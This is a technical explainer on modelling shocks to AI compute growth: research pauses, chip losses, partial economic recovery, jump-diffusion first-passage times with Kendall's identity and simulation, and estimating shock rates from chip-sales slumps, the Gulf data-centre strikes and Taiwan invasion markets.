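Some alternative assumptions change the delays a lot. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model matters much less, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. The model also assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research without needing more compute. If there were one, slower compute growth would hold capability back much less.

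Whitfill and colleagues study a gradual slowdown, but their equations can also be applied to a sudden shock. Suppose a shock permanently halves the company's research compute in the invented example. With their values of 0.454 for θ and 0.95 for φ, newly trained models immediately have horizons 27% shorter than they would have had, equivalent to a three-month delay. The company keeps its existing algorithms but develops new ones more slowly, so the delay gradually grows to six months. Because the best old model remains in use, the longest available horizon stays flat for at least three months and then starts rising again.

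### A research pause while compute keeps growing

A pause in research has almost the opposite effect, because it stops the use of compute but not its growth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI systems have just automated software engineering. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to build AI that dominates top human experts. Compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, and with the capability of the company's best model. Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate.

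If the company pauses capability research for the first 12 months, it finishes only 5.2 months late. Each milestone requires a fixed amount of accumulated research effort, and effort per month doubles every year as compute grows. The paused company loses 12 months of its slowest research and restarts at twice its original speed. For a milestone that was due t months after the start,

delay = (1/γ) × ln(1 + (e^(γ × 12) − 1) × e^(−γt))

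where γ is ln 2/12, the monthly growth of research effort for a fixed share of compute. The very next milestone is the full 12 months late. One due at month 6 is 9.3 months late, one due at month 12 is 7.0 months late, and the last, due at month 18, is 5.2 months late.

A permanent loss of half the company's compute at the start would have the reverse pattern. Under Gan's equations, the milestone due at month 6 would be 2.0 months late and the final one 4.1 months late, and the delay would approach six months if the path continued. Which shock causes the longer delay therefore depends on the milestone being forecast.

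The recovery requires compute to keep growing during the pause. If compute stopped growing too, every milestone would be 12 months late. Gan assumes that it grows and acknowledges this as a limitation. Investors might buy fewer chips for a company that may not use them for research, but customers use 45% of the compute in this scenario and would still want service. The company must also choose to catch up. After a one-year pause, it could follow its original path 12 months late with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the difference for safety research or customers.

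The scenario's division of compute, with 50% for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research, also connects accessible capability with the frontier. A company that suddenly lost half its chips could keep serving all its customers only by cutting capability and safety research to about a tenth of their former compute. Users might notice nothing at first, but capability research would slow to about 30% of its former speed, taking speed as proportional to the square root of compute.

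*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how growth in unused compute creates a strategic risk during a pause agreed by two countries. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. After both have paused for 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more compute for a secret advance. A forecaster who models such a pause as a period of no growth followed by a return to the old growth rate would miss the burst of progress after it ends.

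### How much of a disaster economies recover

The stock model calculates recovery from production and wear. A forecaster can't do that for a financial crisis or a long war, and has to look at how economies have recovered in the past. Barro's model of national output, described earlier, treats disasters as instantaneous and permanent. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013), which Barro co-wrote, drops both assumptions. It fits a model to more than a century of consumer spending data from 24 countries to estimate when each disaster began, how long it lasted and how much of the loss was permanent. Roughly half the drop in consumption was later reversed.

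In a working-paper version by Nakamura and colleagues (2010, revised 2012), the average disaster took about six years to reach its lowest point, with consumption down about 30%, and the lasting loss was about 15%. Most of the disasters happened during the two world wars and the Great Depression.

These estimates depend heavily on the model. A 2008 draft by Ursua, Steinsson and colleagues estimated an average drop of 19%, two thirds of which was lasting. It also estimated only a 47% chance that a disaster would continue from one year to the next, which implies an average length of just under two years, compared with six in the later version. To get any estimate, the researchers had to assume that disasters have the same frequency, size and persistence in every country and period.

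The type of disaster may matter more than the average across disasters. Nakamura and colleagues cite Cerra and Saxena, who studied 190 countries and found no recovery in output after financial crises and political shocks, and partial recovery after civil wars. They also cite Davis and Weinstein, who found that cities recovered strongly after large shocks. Together with the stock model, these findings suggest that a financial crisis could do more lasting damage to compute than bombing would, although it destroys no chips. Production can repair the fall in u that bombing causes, but a crisis that permanently reduces investment lowers v.

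The figure of one half does not transfer directly to AI, because a country rebuilding after a war can copy technology that other countries kept developing, whereas the world's chip industry would have no one to copy. But knowledge of how to make the lost chips would mostly survive, which is a reason to expect at least partial recovery.

Recovery can also fail once a shock passes a certain size. *V-, U-, L-, or W-shaped economic recovery after COVID* (2020) simulated an economy in which consumers temporarily cut their spending. After a three-month cut of less than 50%, the economy recovered quickly, but larger cuts led to a lasting slump. For cuts lasting six or nine months, the threshold was 40%. A chip industry whose customers stopped buying for most of a year might have a similar threshold, beyond which suppliers go bankrupt and their skills are lost. If so, the recovered share would shrink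 as the shock grew, and a single average share would understate the damage from the largest shocks.

### Adding recovery to the equation

The simplest way to include recovery is to divide each log jump into a lasting part and a part that fades. Let r be the share of the log loss that the economy eventually recovers and κ the speed at which it does so. A shock J that struck at time t₁ then contributes

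J × [(1 − r) + r × e^(−κ(t − t₁))]

to the logarithm of compute at a later time t. Setting r to zero gives Merton's permanent jump, and setting it to one makes every loss temporary. Log growth now depends on the lasting part alone:

average log growth = b + λ × (1 − r) × E[J]

If half of each log loss in the example is recoverable, a halving first cuts the stock to 50% of its trend, and the stock then recovers to 71%. The lasting delay is three months, rather than the six months caused by a fully permanent loss. Average growth is 3.86× a year, compared with 3.73× if shocks are permanent and 4× if there are none. The recovery speed κ affects only how long the temporary part of the loss lasts.

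The stock model gives the drop and recovery after physical damage to chips and factories. If a shock destroys half the chips and a quarter of production, the stock falls to 50% of trend, then climbs to 75% at rate b + d. The forecaster needs historical estimates of r only when it is unclear how much production will return.

Smooth recovery is the wrong model for a suspension like that of Fable 5, where access returned in one step. *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing* (2026), a paper on asset prices, describes a suitable alternative, a two-state economy that starts in a disaster. Recovery arrives at random, at a constant rate, and multiplies consumption by a fixed factor. The economy in that example never returns to disaster, but a forecaster can add a rate for new disasters so that the two states alternate.

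For instance, if each suspension ends at a constant rate of two per year, suspensions last six months on average, and 14% of them last more than a year. One suspension of 19 days is weak evidence about the true rate. The constant rate implies that a ban that has already lasted a year is as likely to end next month as one that began yesterday. This is doubtful for political decisions, because a government that has kept a ban for a year has probably built its policy around it.

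## Calculating when a compute threshold is reached

AI forecasters often have to estimate a date, such as when the world will have a hundred times as many AI chips as today. In a jump-diffusion model, this date is a first-passage time, the first moment at which a process reaches a given level. The first-passage time varies between runs, so the model gives a distribution of dates.

In this section, compute again means the installed stock of AI chips, and losses are permanent, as in Merton's equation. If shocks mainly hit chip production, the same formulas give the date when production reaches a threshold. The stock starts at 1, so its logarithm X starts at zero, and the stock has grown a hundredfold when X reaches x = ln 100 = 4.605.

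### What an average path leaves out

The date when an average path meets the threshold does not show how likely it is that compute will still be below the threshold in year five. In the invented example, average compute grows at a log rate of 1.368 a year and reaches a hundredfold increase after 3.37 years. Average log compute grows at 1.317 a year and reaches the same threshold after 3.50 years, which is also the mean first-passage time.

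Another shortcut is to simulate each run's compute on a given date and count the runs at or above the threshold. That count misses runs that reached the threshold earlier and have since fallen below it. After four years, 86.3% of runs in the example have reached a hundredfold increase at some point, but only 84.5% are at or above it then. The first figure suits estimates of when someone could first train a model of a certain size, because a trained model remains usable after a later loss of chips. The second suits estimates of how many users the world's chips could serve on that date.

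### Crossing the threshold between shocks

If every shock is a loss, a run that starts below the threshold can only rise above it between shocks, when the path is continuous. X therefore equals x exactly at the first-passage time. Kuznetsov, Kyprianou and Rivero (2011), in *The theory of scale functions for spectrally negative Lévy processes*, call this creeping upwards. It holds for any process with independent, identically distributed changes and only downward jumps, provided that the path reaches the level.

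The stock of compute may drop below a minimum in a single jump and land far beneath it, so the formulas below do not give the date when it first falls below that minimum.

### The mean and variance of the date

The calculation uses a function called the Laplace exponent:

ψ(θ) = bθ + σ²θ²/2 + λ(E[e^(θJ)] − 1)

It is defined so that the average of e^(θX(t)) equals e^(ψ(θ)t). At θ = 1, e^X is compute itself, so ψ(1) is the growth rate of average compute, 1.368. Near θ = 0, the exponent describes the logarithm:

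ψ′(0) = b + λE[J] = 1.386 − 0.069 = 1.317

ψ″(0) = σ² + λE[J²] = 0.0625 + 0.0480 = 0.1105

These are the average log growth per year and the variance of log growth per year.

Subtracting average growth from log compute leaves X(t) − ψ′(0)t, which has an average of zero on every date. When ψ′(0) is positive, the average is also zero at the random time when X first reaches x. X equals x at that time in every run, so the mean first-passage time is x/ψ′(0).

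Kuznetsov and colleagues apply the same idea to e^(θX(t) − ψ(θ)t), whose average is always 1. Let τ be the first-passage time and, for any q above zero, let Φ(q) be the positive value of θ at which ψ(θ) = q. Stopping at the crossing gives

E[e^(−qτ)] = e^(−Φ(q)x)

This equation contains the whole distribution of τ in coded form. Differentiating its logarithm once and then twice at q = 0 yields

mean of τ = x / ψ′(0)

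variance of τ = x × ψ″(0) / ψ′(0)³

Both formulas require positive average log growth. If it is negative, some runs never reach the threshold, and the probability of reaching it is e^(−Φ(0)x), where Φ(0) is the positive root of ψ(θ) = 0. If the example had three halvings a year, above the break-even rate of two, about one run in 220 would ever reach a hundredfold increase.

### A hundredfold increase in the example

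Without shocks, the mean time to reach the threshold is 4.605/1.386 = 3.32 years, with a standard deviation of 0.33 years. Shocks raise the mean to 4.605/1.317 = 3.50 years and the standard deviation to 0.47 years.

Shocks delay the mean arrival time by only about two months because growth is fast. At 0.1 shocks a year, a run has 0.35 shocks on average before it reaches the threshold, and each adds half a year. About 72% of runs reach the threshold before any shock, taking 3.31 years on average, while the other 28% take an average of 3.97 years.

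When compute grows more slowly, there is more time for shocks to occur before it reaches the threshold, and each shock causes a longer delay. If compute grew 1.4× a year between shocks, the same halvings would raise the mean time to reach the threshold from 13.7 to 17.2 years and the standard deviation from 2.7 to 5.2 years.

The mean and variance of the time to reach a threshold are both proportional to x, the logarithmic distance to the threshold, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of x. A millionfold increase in compute is three times as far away on the logarithmic scale as a hundredfold increase, and takes 10.5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 0.82 years.

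The mean also doesn't depend on how much shock sizes vary, as long as the average log loss stays the same. If losses follow the one-sided exponential with an average of 0.693, the mean remains 3.50 years, but the standard deviation rises from 0.47 to 0.57.

### Kendall's identity

A mean and a standard deviation are not enough for a distribution with a long tail on one side. For processes that jump only downward, Kendall's identity gives the full density of the first-passage time:

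density of τ at t = (x/t) × density of X(t) at x

The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of log compute on a fixed date, which is far easier to calculate than any property of whole paths. Chaumont and Małecki (2018), in *Short proofs in extrema of spectrally one sided Lévy processes*, prove the identity for the mirror image, a process that jumps only upward and reaches a level below its start. They trace it to David Kendall's work on when a reservoir first runs empty, and derive it from the ballot theorem, an 1887 result about counting votes.

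A small election shows where the factor x/t comes from. Suppose a candidate wins three votes out of four and so finishes two ahead. If the opposing vote comes third or last, the candidate is already two ahead after two votes, but if it comes first or second, the candidate gets two ahead only with the final vote. So the lead of two first appears with the final vote in two of the four possible orders. In general, if a candidate finishes k ahead after n votes, the lead of k first appears with the final vote in a share k/n of the orders. Noise and shocks in the compute equation are also equally likely to come in any order, so a similar count works there. In continuous time, x/t is the average speed of a path that climbs to x by time t, and multiplying by it converts a density per unit of log compute into a density per year.

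If every shock is a halving, log compute after n shocks is normal with mean bt − 0.693n and variance σ²t. The identity then becomes

density of τ at t = (x/t) × Σ [e^(−λt)(λt)^n / n!] × [normal density at x]

where the sum runs over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At t = 4, the density of log compute at 4.605 is 0.310. Multiplying by 4.605/4 gives 0.357 per year, or a chance of about 3.0% that the crossing falls in the month around the end of year four. Without shocks, the chance is 1.3%. A spreadsheet can add up these densities over all dates to get the figures below.

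| Time to a hundredfold increase | Without shocks | With shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.32 years | 3.50 years |
| Standard deviation | 0.33 years | 0.47 years |
| 5th percentile | 2.81 years | 2.85 years |
| Median | 3.31 years | 3.43 years |
| 95th percentile | 3.89 years | 4.37 years |
| 99th percentile | 4.16 years | 4.90 years |
| Chance of more than 4 years | 2.7% | 14% |
| Chance of more than 4.5 years | 0.09% | 3.4% |
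| Chance of more than 5 years | 0.001% | 0.7% |

Shocks greatly delay the late dates but hardly change the early ones, because the earliest runs are those without shocks. Only 5.6% of runs have two or more shocks before reaching the threshold, but these make up nearly three quarters of the runs that take more than four and a half years. Fitting a normal distribution to the mean and standard deviation would give a 0.07% chance of taking more than five years, a tenth of the correct figure.

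### Jumps that overshoot the threshold

If some jumps go up, a run can leap over the threshold and land above it. The formulas then fail, because they rely on X being exactly x at the crossing. The argument for the mean needs only a small repair, however. X now equals x plus the overshoot, so

mean of τ = (x + average overshoot) / average log growth

The hard part is finding the average overshoot, which is how far a jump lands beyond the threshold on average. The size of an overshoot generally depends on how close the run was to the threshold before the jump, and that depends on the whole path up to then.

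Kou and Wang (2002) showed in *First Passage Times of a Jump Diffusion Process*, a preprint of their 2003 paper, that Kou's two-sided exponential distribution removes this difficulty. Exponential jumps are memoryless, so the part of a jump above the threshold has the same distribution as a complete upward jump, however far below the threshold the run was before it jumped. If log gains average 0.25, runs that jump over the threshold land 0.25 above it on average. For these runs, the size of the overshoot is also independent of the crossing date. Kou and Wang use these two facts to derive an explicit formula for E[e^(−qτ)], and note that such formulas seem very hard to obtain for other two-sided jumps.

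Computing probabilities from that formula requires a numerical method called Laplace inversion. Kou and Wang's inversion method takes only a few lines of code but typically needs 30 to 80 digits of precision. *Pricing Path-Dependent Options with Jump Risk via Laplace Transforms* (Kou, Petrella and Wang, 2005) instead uses a method that works with ordinary precision.

Overshoot, the amount by which a jump carries a quantity past the threshold, is usually too small to matter for compute. Suppose jumps have exponentially distributed log sizes, with losses averaging 0.693 and arriving at a rate of 0.1 a year, and gains averaging 0.25 and arriving at 0.04 a year. By Kou and Wang's formula, 0.7% of runs cross the threshold in a jump, and ignoring the overshoot would move the mean date by about half a day. Overshoot matters more for a quantity that grows mainly in jumps, as AI capability might.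 If all growth came from jumps averaging 0.25, every run would overshoot, and a hundredfold increase would take about 5% longer than the log distance x divided by average growth.

### Simulating the first-passage time

Simulation is slower than a formula but works for any distribution of shock sizes. The version below uses month ends as a grid.

1. Start a run at X = 0. Draw the waiting time until each shock as −ln(U)/λ, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and continue until the shocks reach the end of the forecast period, for example 20 years.
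2. Draw a log jump J for each shock from the chosen distribution.
3. Put the shock dates and the month ends into one list in order of time. For each interval of w years between neighbouring dates, add b × w to X, plus a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ√w.
4. If X is now at or above x, the run has crossed. If X was below x at both ends of the interval, calculate the chance that it crossed and came back in between, and use another random number to decide whether it did.
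5. If the interval ends with a shock, add J to X after this check. With upward jumps, check again whether X has reached x.
6. When a run crosses at a shock, record the date of the shock. For any other crossing, record the middle of the interval, which is wrong by at most half a month. Then start the next run.

A run that has not crossed the threshold after 20 years counts as "later than 20 years". Leaving such runs out would remove the outcomes that the shock model is meant to capture.

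The chance in step 4 comes from the theory of the Brownian bridge, a Brownian path with both ends fixed. Zhang and Melnik, in *Monte-Carlo Simulations of the First Passage Time for Multivariate Jump-Diffusion Processes*, give it for a company whose value falls to a default level. Turned upside down for a rising stock, it is

chance of a missed crossing = exp(−2(x − X₁)(x − X₂) / (σ²w))

where X₁ and X₂ are the levels at the two ends, before any shock. Suppose the stock in the example stands at about 95 times its starting size at two successive month ends. The formula gives a 38% chance that it touched 100 at some point during the month.

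Without this check and the correction to the middle of the interval, a simulation that used only month-end values would date the hundredfold increase about three weeks late on average. Kou and Wang found a similar error when simulating the chance that an asset price rises by 35% within a year. The correct answer was 25.6%, but their simulation gave 24.4% with 200 steps and 25.1% with 2,000. The 2,000-step simulation took an hour and twenty minutes on a computer of the time. They cite a proof that, for Brownian motion, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps.

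The bridge formula also makes most of the grid unnecessary. *Using Brownian bridge for fast simulation of jump-diffusion processes and barrier options* (Metwally and Atiya, 2002) proposes calculating the level only at the shocks and treating the path between them as a Brownian bridge. Zhang and Melnik estimate the potential saving at a factor of 10 to 30.

The method in *Exact simulation of the first passage time through a given level* (Herrmann and Massin, 2021) has no grid error. It draws the date on which a path without shocks would reach the threshold and, separately, the date of the first shock. If the crossing comes first, the run ends. Otherwise, the method draws the level just before the shock, given that the path has not yet crossed, then applies the shock and starts again from the new level. With constant drift and noise, as in the compute equation, the crossing date without shocks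 follows a standard distribution, the inverse Gaussian. The method also covers drift and noise that change with the level, though its conditions limit how steeply the drift can rise.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a forecaster interested in the capability has to lower the threshold over time. If the requirement halves every year, the gap closes by an extra 0.693 a year, and all the formulas still hold once this is added to b. A requirement that starts at a hundred times today's stock would then be met after 2.29 years on average. *The hybrid exact scheme for the simulation of first-passage times of jump-diffusions* (Desmettre, Khurana and Meddah, 2025) extends the exact approach to thresholds that move less regularly.

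The formulas also fail when there is partial recovery after a shock, because growth then depends on the time since the last shock. A simulation can handle this by tracking the lasting and temporary parts of each loss separately.

### The number of runs for a rare tail

If the true chance of an outcome is p, the share of N runs in which it occurs has a relative error of about

√((1 − p) / (pN))

To estimate a small probability to within about 10%, a forecaster needs roughly 100 runs in which the event happens. For the 0.7% chance of more than five years, that means about 13,000 runs in total. Estimating a one-in-a-thousand chance takes 100,000 runs, and a one-in-a-million chance takes 100 million. Zhang and Melnik used 50,000 runs for each step of fitting their parameters and 500,000 for the final results. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 runs, its chance could still be 0.3%.

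Importance sampling reduces the work by making shocks artificially common and then giving each run a weight that corrects for it. If the simulation draws shocks at 0.5 a year when the true rate is 0.1, a run that suffers n shocks before crossing at time τ gets the weight

(0.1/0.5)^n × e^((0.5 − 0.1)τ)

A run that crosses the threshold after five years and three shocks would count as 0.059 of a run. The simulation then produces many runs that cross it late, each with a small weight.

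More runs cannot correct a mistake in the model or the code. A forecaster can find many coding errors by running the example with halvings only and comparing the result with the table above.

### Uncertainty about the parameters

So far, every run has used the same known parameters for growth, noise and shocks. In practice a forecaster is unsure of all of them, including the arrival rate of shocks, and must add an outer loop to the simulation. The outer loop draws a set of parameters, and the inner loop simulates runs with that set. If only the overall distribution of dates matters, the forecaster can simulate one run per set and pool the results. Finding out how much of the spread in dates comes from uncertainty about the parameters takes many runs per set. If every shock is a loss, Kendall's identity can replace the inner loop and save most of the computing time.

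Suppose growth without shocks is equally likely to be 3× or 5× a year, with everything else as in the example. The mean time to a hundredfold increase is 4.47 years in the slow case and 2.99 in the fast one. Together they average 3.73 years, later than the 3.50 years for 4× growth, because slow growth adds more time than fast growth saves. The total variance is the average variance within the two cases plus the variance between their means:

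0.303 + 0.551 = 0.854

The standard deviation is therefore 0.92 years, about twice what it would be if the growth rate were known. Uncertainty about that rate accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance.

Each run must keep its parameters from start to finish. If the program drew a new growth rate every year, fast and slow years would partly cancel within each run, and the forecast would look far more certain than it is.

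## Estimating how often shocks come and how large they are

Forecasting with the compute equation requires an arrival rate for shocks and a distribution of their sizes. The invented example assumes 0.1 shocks a year, each of which halves compute, meaning the world's installed stock of AI chips. The history of that stock is too short for estimating either the rate or the distribution. It covers about fifteen years, and no shock in that time came close to halving the stock.

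Forecasters have to rely on data from disasters in older industries and whole economies, people's probability estimates for particular events, and market prices. None of these sources directly measures losses of AI chips, so much of the work is adjusting for the difference.

### Losses so far

War has already damaged large data centres. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting, according to CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers*.

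AWS groups its data centres into availability zones, and its Bahrain and UAE regions had three each. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes an internal memo that listed one zone in each region as "hard down" and another as impaired. Later in April a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region went offline. In September AWS announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the UAE zones (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Most Bahrain customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

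AWS reported how many zones were damaged, not how many chips, so we can only guess what share of the world's AI compute was lost, though it was probably tiny. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, compares the loss with the $220 billion that Amazon has committed to infrastructure for 2026 alone. Even if the lost zones had held 1% of the world's AI chips, the log jump would be −0.01, which growth in the invented example would offset in less than three days.

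Chip production has had similarly small interruptions. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, put its losses from a January 2025 earthquake at about NT$5.3 billion, or 0.6% of that quarter's revenue. After a stronger earthquake in April 2024, it had more than 70% of its factory tools running again within ten hours.

The count depends on the smallest loss that qualifies as a shock. It is zero if the minimum is 20% of the world's AI chips, and at least one if any wartime destruction of a data centre qualifies. Under the looser definition, the Gulf strikes should count as one event because a single war caused them all.

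### What fifteen quiet years allow

If shocks arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of none in 15 years is e^(−15λ). At the example's rate of 0.1 a year, that chance is 22%, so a record without shocks is unsurprising. At 0.2 a year, it is 5%. This makes 0.2 the 95% upper bound on λ, because the chance would be below 5% at any higher rate.

The data set no lower bound. A forecaster who wants a single number has to add a prior distribution, a statement of which rates seemed plausible before seeing the data. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which for a Poisson rate is proportional to 1/√λ. It gives consistent answers whether the forecaster works with the rate or with the average interval between shocks. After n shocks in T years, the average of the updated distribution is

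posterior mean = (n + ½) / T

With no shocks in 15 years, the mean estimated rate is 0.033 shocks a year, or one every 30 years. The distribution around this mean is very lopsided, with half of it below 0.015 and 5% above 0.13.

Much of the Jeffreys estimate of 0.033 large shocks a year comes from the prior. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives (n + 1)/T, or 0.067. One large shock tomorrow would triple the Jeffreys estimate to 0.1. A forecaster would need roughly a hundred shocks to know the rate to within about 10%. At 0.1 shocks a year, that would take about a thousand years.

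It would also be a mistake to put the posterior mean into the Poisson formula as if it were the known rate. That gives a 28% chance of at least one shock in the next ten years. Averaging over the whole distribution of possible rates gives

chance of a shock within t years = 1 − √(T / (T + t))

which is 23% for T = 15 and t = 10. The chance is lower because high rates raise the mean a lot, but the chance of at least one shock can't exceed 100% however high the rate.

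Fifteen years may also be too long a period to count. In 2010 there were hardly any AI chips, and no army had a reason to attack them. By April 2026, Kantrowitz reported, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were threatening Microsoft, Google and Apple as well as Amazon. If only the last five years are comparable to the future, the upper bound rises to 0.6 a year and the Jeffreys mean rises to 0.1.

On the size of a large shock, a record without one has no information at all.

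### How maximum likelihood fails

Statisticians usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This method can give meaningless results for a jump-diffusion with lognormal shocks, so a forecaster can't simply apply it to the growth rates of compute to separate shocks from ordinary variation.

Suppose log growth in five successive years was 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. If the drift b is exactly 1.4 and the noise σ shrinks towards zero, the third year fits the trend exactly and the other four count as years with shocks. The bell curve for years without shocks becomes a spike at 1.4 whose height is proportional to 1/σ. The other four years keep a finite, nonzero probability density, because shock sizes vary. The likelihood is the product of the five densities, so each tenfold cut in σ raises it about tenfold, without limit.

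The best-fitting model therefore has no noise and a shock almost every year, which is absurd. It would fit just as well with a drift of 1.1 or 1.6.

Nicholas Kiefer described the general problem in *Discrete Parameter Variation* (1978), for models in which each observation comes from one of two normal distributions and nobody knows which. He showed that the likelihood has no global maximum, but that one of its local maxima approaches the true parameters as the data accumulate. Peter Honoré's *Pitfalls in Estimating Jump-Diffusion Models* (1998) applied this analysis to share prices and warned that earlier estimates of jumps could have failed in the same way. Honoré restricted the ratio between the variance with a jump and the variance without one, so that σ can't shrink to zero by itself.

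The one-sided exponential distribution recommended earlier for losses has the same problem. Its shocks can only lower growth, so in the degenerate fit the trend equals the fastest year, 1.6, and every slower year reflects a loss. A fixed loss avoids this, because with σ near zero all the remaining years would have to lie a whole number of halvings below the trend.

Local peaks in the likelihood are little help when the record is as short as the one for AI chip sales. If the record contains no real shock, the sensible peak may also be at a shock rate of λ = 0, where the size parameters drop out of the equation and every distribution of losses fits equally well.

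Setting a minimum shock size works better if the data are frequent enough. With σ at 0.25 a year, the standard deviation of ordinary variation over one month is about 0.072, so a sudden 20% loss would be three standard deviations below the trend. In yearly data, the same loss is less than one standard deviation and would not stand out. With monthly data, the forecaster can count the months with shocks directly, without any optimisation. For AI chips the count is zero, so useful estimates have to come from outside that record.

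### Slumps in chip sales and a flood in Thailand

The wider chip industry has a much longer history. Annual world chip sales fell by 8% or more in four of the years from 2001 to 2025, according to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, the industry's data service.

| Year | Change in world chip sales | Log change |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −32% | −0.39 |
| 2009 | −9% | −0.09 |
| 2019 | −12% | −0.13 |
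| 2023 | −8% | −0.09 |

Four slumps in 25 years is a rate of 0.16 a year, and their average log loss was 0.17. Compounded, the four losses leave almost exactly half of the original sales, which is about what one shock leaves in the invented example.

Chip sales measure production, so a slump in sales counts as a shock that lowers chip output but leaves existing chips running. Sales are also measured in dollars, so when memory chip prices fall, as they did in 2019 and 2023, revenue falls by more than the processing capacity shipped. Part of the 2001 slump was the end of the previous year's boom.

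Sales across the whole chip industry can be a poor guide to sales of AI chips. In 2023, total chip sales fell by 8% while Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue roughly tripled, so a forecaster who treated the industry's slump as a shock to AI compute would have got the direction wrong. Industry slumps are better evidence of what would happen if AI buyers lost funding or confidence at the same time, which hasn't happened yet.

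The floods in Thailand in late 2011 are a closer match for a supply shock. Thailand was a centre of the hard-disk industry, and the floods closed factories belonging to Western Digital, one of the two largest manufacturers. Its shipments fell from about 58 million drives in one quarter to 28.5 million the next. Worldwide shipments fell less, by around 30%, because competitors elsewhere kept working, although some ran short of Thai parts. Western Digital's shipments rose to 44 million drives in the following quarter.

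The flood did not affect hard disks already installed in computers, so in the stock model u stayed at 1 and v fell to about 0.7. If AI chip production in the example fell to 70% of trend for six months, the installed stock would end that period at 84% of its trend, then return to trend as production recovered.

The flood gives a believable size for a regional disaster in a concentrated industry but a poor estimate of how often one happens, because people remember it for its severity and nobody keeps a list of concentrated industries that had no such disaster. One flood in 30 years of disk-making suggests a rate of about 0.03 a year. If ten industries were equally concentrated over those 30 years and only one had such a disaster, the rate for each is about 0.003 a year.

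### Disasters to whole economies

Barro avoided that kind of selection by looking at many countries over a fixed period. He counted 60 falls of at least 15% in output per head among 35 countries in the twentieth century, a rate of 1.7% per country per year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%, equivalent to a fall of about 0.34 in log output.

Barro's rate is for one country, but the stock of AI chips is spread over many. Most of his disasters belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression, so a count for the whole world is closer to three in a hundred years. With that count, the Jeffreys formula gives a rate of 0.035 a year, with a 90% range from 0.011 to 0.070. This is nearly the same as the 0.033 estimated from fifteen years of AI without a shock, but the agreement is weak evidence because the AI figure comes mostly from its prior.

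Pindyck and Wang's model is closer to the compute equation because its shocks destroy part of a growing stock of capital. The surviving fraction also follows the one-sided exponential model, with the distribution y^η. In the version published in 2013, they infer the parameters from economic and financial data instead of counting disasters. They estimate that shocks come about 0.73 times a year, that η is about 23, and that the average shock destroys 4% of the capital.

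These are frequent small losses, and the fitted curve makes large ones almost impossible. The chance that a shock destroys more than half the capital is 0.5^23, roughly one in ten million, so at 0.73 shocks a year it would happen about once in 13 million years. That figure is not credible for AI chips, because a single country makes most of the advanced ones. The parameters may describe ordinary setbacks well, but the probability of extreme losses is extrapolated from them.

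| Source of the figures | Shocks per year | Average log loss | Log growth lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales, 2001–2025 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.028 |
| One country's output (Barro) | 0.017 | 0.34 | 0.006 |
| Worldwide disasters, with Barro's average loss | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.010 |
| Capital stock (Pindyck and Wang) | 0.73 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Invented example | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.069 |

The last column is the rate times the average log loss, which is how much shocks reduce long-run growth if losses are permanent. The invented example's figure is more than twice that of any of the analogues. Many of the historical losses were partly temporary, so they reduced long-run growth by less than the column shows. A growth trend fitted to a long series such as chip sales already includes the effect of past slumps.

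To combine an analogue with AI's own record, a forecaster can add the two sets of events and years after giving the analogue a weight w between 0 and 1:

rate = (½ + w × n₀ + n) / (w × T₀ + T)

Here n₀ is the number of shocks in the analogue's T₀ years. With a weight of a quarter, three worldwide disasters in a century and no AI shocks in 15 years give a rate of 1.25/40, or 0.031 a year. The result hardly changes at other weights, because the two sources happen to give similar rates. Using the chip slumps as the analogue instead gives 0.071 at the same weight and 0.113 at full weight. The choice of analogue therefore matters more than the choice of weight, and it has to be made by judgement. A model that uses the slumps' rate must also use their much smaller sizes, because neither record contains losses of half at that rate.

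### Turning stated probabilities into rates

For a particular danger, such as a war over Taiwan, forecasters can use probabilities that other people have already stated. If an event has a probability p of happening within t years, and its rate is constant, then

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t

Dividing p by t gives nearly the same answer when p is small, but too low an answer when it is large.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes two probabilities from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Traders put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The chance of no invasion thus falls from 78% to 63% over the two years between those dates, so the rate in that period is

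λ = ln(0.78 / 0.63) / 2 = 0.107 a year

The implied rate before the end of 2027 depends on when the author looked at the market. The post gives Xi Jinping's age as 72, which dates it to between June 2025 and June 2026 and puts the rate between 0.10 and 0.16 a year. So the traders expected the risk to be roughly steady, or slightly higher in the early years. The author thought the market's 22% was perhaps a bit high and had bet against it.

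A rate taken from the gap between two prices is sensitive to small errors in either. If the true market views were 20% and 39%, the rate would be 0.14, and if they were 24% and 35%, it would be 0.08.

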